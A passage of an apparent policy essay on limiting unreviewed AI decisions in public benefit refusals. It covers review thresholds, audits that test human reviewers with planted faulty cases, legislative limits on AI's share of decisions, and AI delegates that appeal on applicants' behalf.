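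Suppose an agency issues 100,000 refusals, cuts and cancellations a year, and AI decides 40,000 of them with no human review. To reduce the unreviewed share from 40% to 25%, staff would have to review another 15,000 cases a year. At half an hour each, this would take 7,500 hours, a year's work for about five full-time caseworkers.

The last column of the table is as important as the levels, because a trigger that nobody has to act on has little effect. The law could add a default so that unexamined refusals and cuts would stop taking effect if the minister did nothing within 90 days. Otherwise, citizens might have to go to court, which can take years. South Africa introduced a relief grant in May 2020 and used an automated system to vet applicants. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a think tank and a civil society movement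 challenged the system, and the High Court found it unconstitutional. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal.

The developer would have a smaller role. Its contract could require the agency to publish the unreviewed share, and its risk report could list every agency where that share is above 25%. This would connect the developer's safety framework to the public indicator without making the developer responsible for benefits policy.

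### When review becomes a formality

If caseworkers spent six minutes on each case instead of half an hour, one person could do the work of the five. An agency that wanted to meet the 25% limit cheaply would have good reason to prefer the shorter time, and the published share would be the same either way.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. An audit office could add 200 faulty refusals to the queue and withdraw them before they affected anyone. If the reviewers caught 60, their detection rate would be 30%. An agency whose staff examined 75% of its refusals would then be effectively reviewing only about 22.5% of them (30% of 75%). The legislature could base the trigger on this adjusted figure, so that agencies gained little from superficial review. The adjustment would be rough, since planted mistakes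 may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

A commenter on the post warned that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect. They can also miss problems in the organisation, such as failing to act on a warning for fear of liability or responding too slowly. Auditors would therefore also need to check how often a reviewer's objection changed the decision and how long the change took.

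A careful reviewer can still approve a wrong decision if the information in the file is wrong. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimated that Sweden's social insurance agency sets benefits too low in around 40,000 cases a year. The main reason is that many applicants confirm old income details and the agency does only limited checks. The auditors did not blame AI for these errors. To find such errors, an auditor has to compare some of the files with outside records, such as employers' payrolls.

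### What level is too high?

Nobody has established how much human influence is enough. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to work out at what point its loss becomes critical, and Moon and Boudreaux say there are no widely accepted measures of the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks rarely set numerical limits even for better-understood dangers, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

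Legislatures often have to set thresholds that science can't determine, such as the voting age. For benefit refusals, they could base the limit on AI decisions on how many the agency's staff could take over. If the staff could handle another 25% of refusals within three months, AI could be allowed to make up to 25% without them. If the agency then dismissed half of those staff, it would also have to halve the AI's share. This rule would protect the agency's ability to take decisions back from AI, which is easier to measure than influence.

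The right level of human participation would also differ between fields. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure, each based on what legitimacy and reversibility require in that field. A government would need several indicators and should not average them, because a high level in one area could hide a low level in another. For example, officials could carefully examine every benefit refusal while parliament passed laws that AI had written and few members understood.

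### Would the limits last?

Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, along with limits on AI's autonomy in some fields and on its ownership of assets. They would also tax AI revenue and use some of it to subsidise human participation. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each limit gives up some of the value AI could provide, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A rule that kept people in charge of every important decision in an economy would cost far more than five extra caseworkers.

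For this reason, "Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. A developer's framework couldn't bring about most of this, but a developer could build the delegates. If an agency's AI system refused someone a benefit, for example, the applicant's delegate might find that the income figure was out of date and file an appeal within minutes. The applicant would have a better chance of being paid, but would depend on one AI system to argue with another, and would still need an official with the authority to overrule both.
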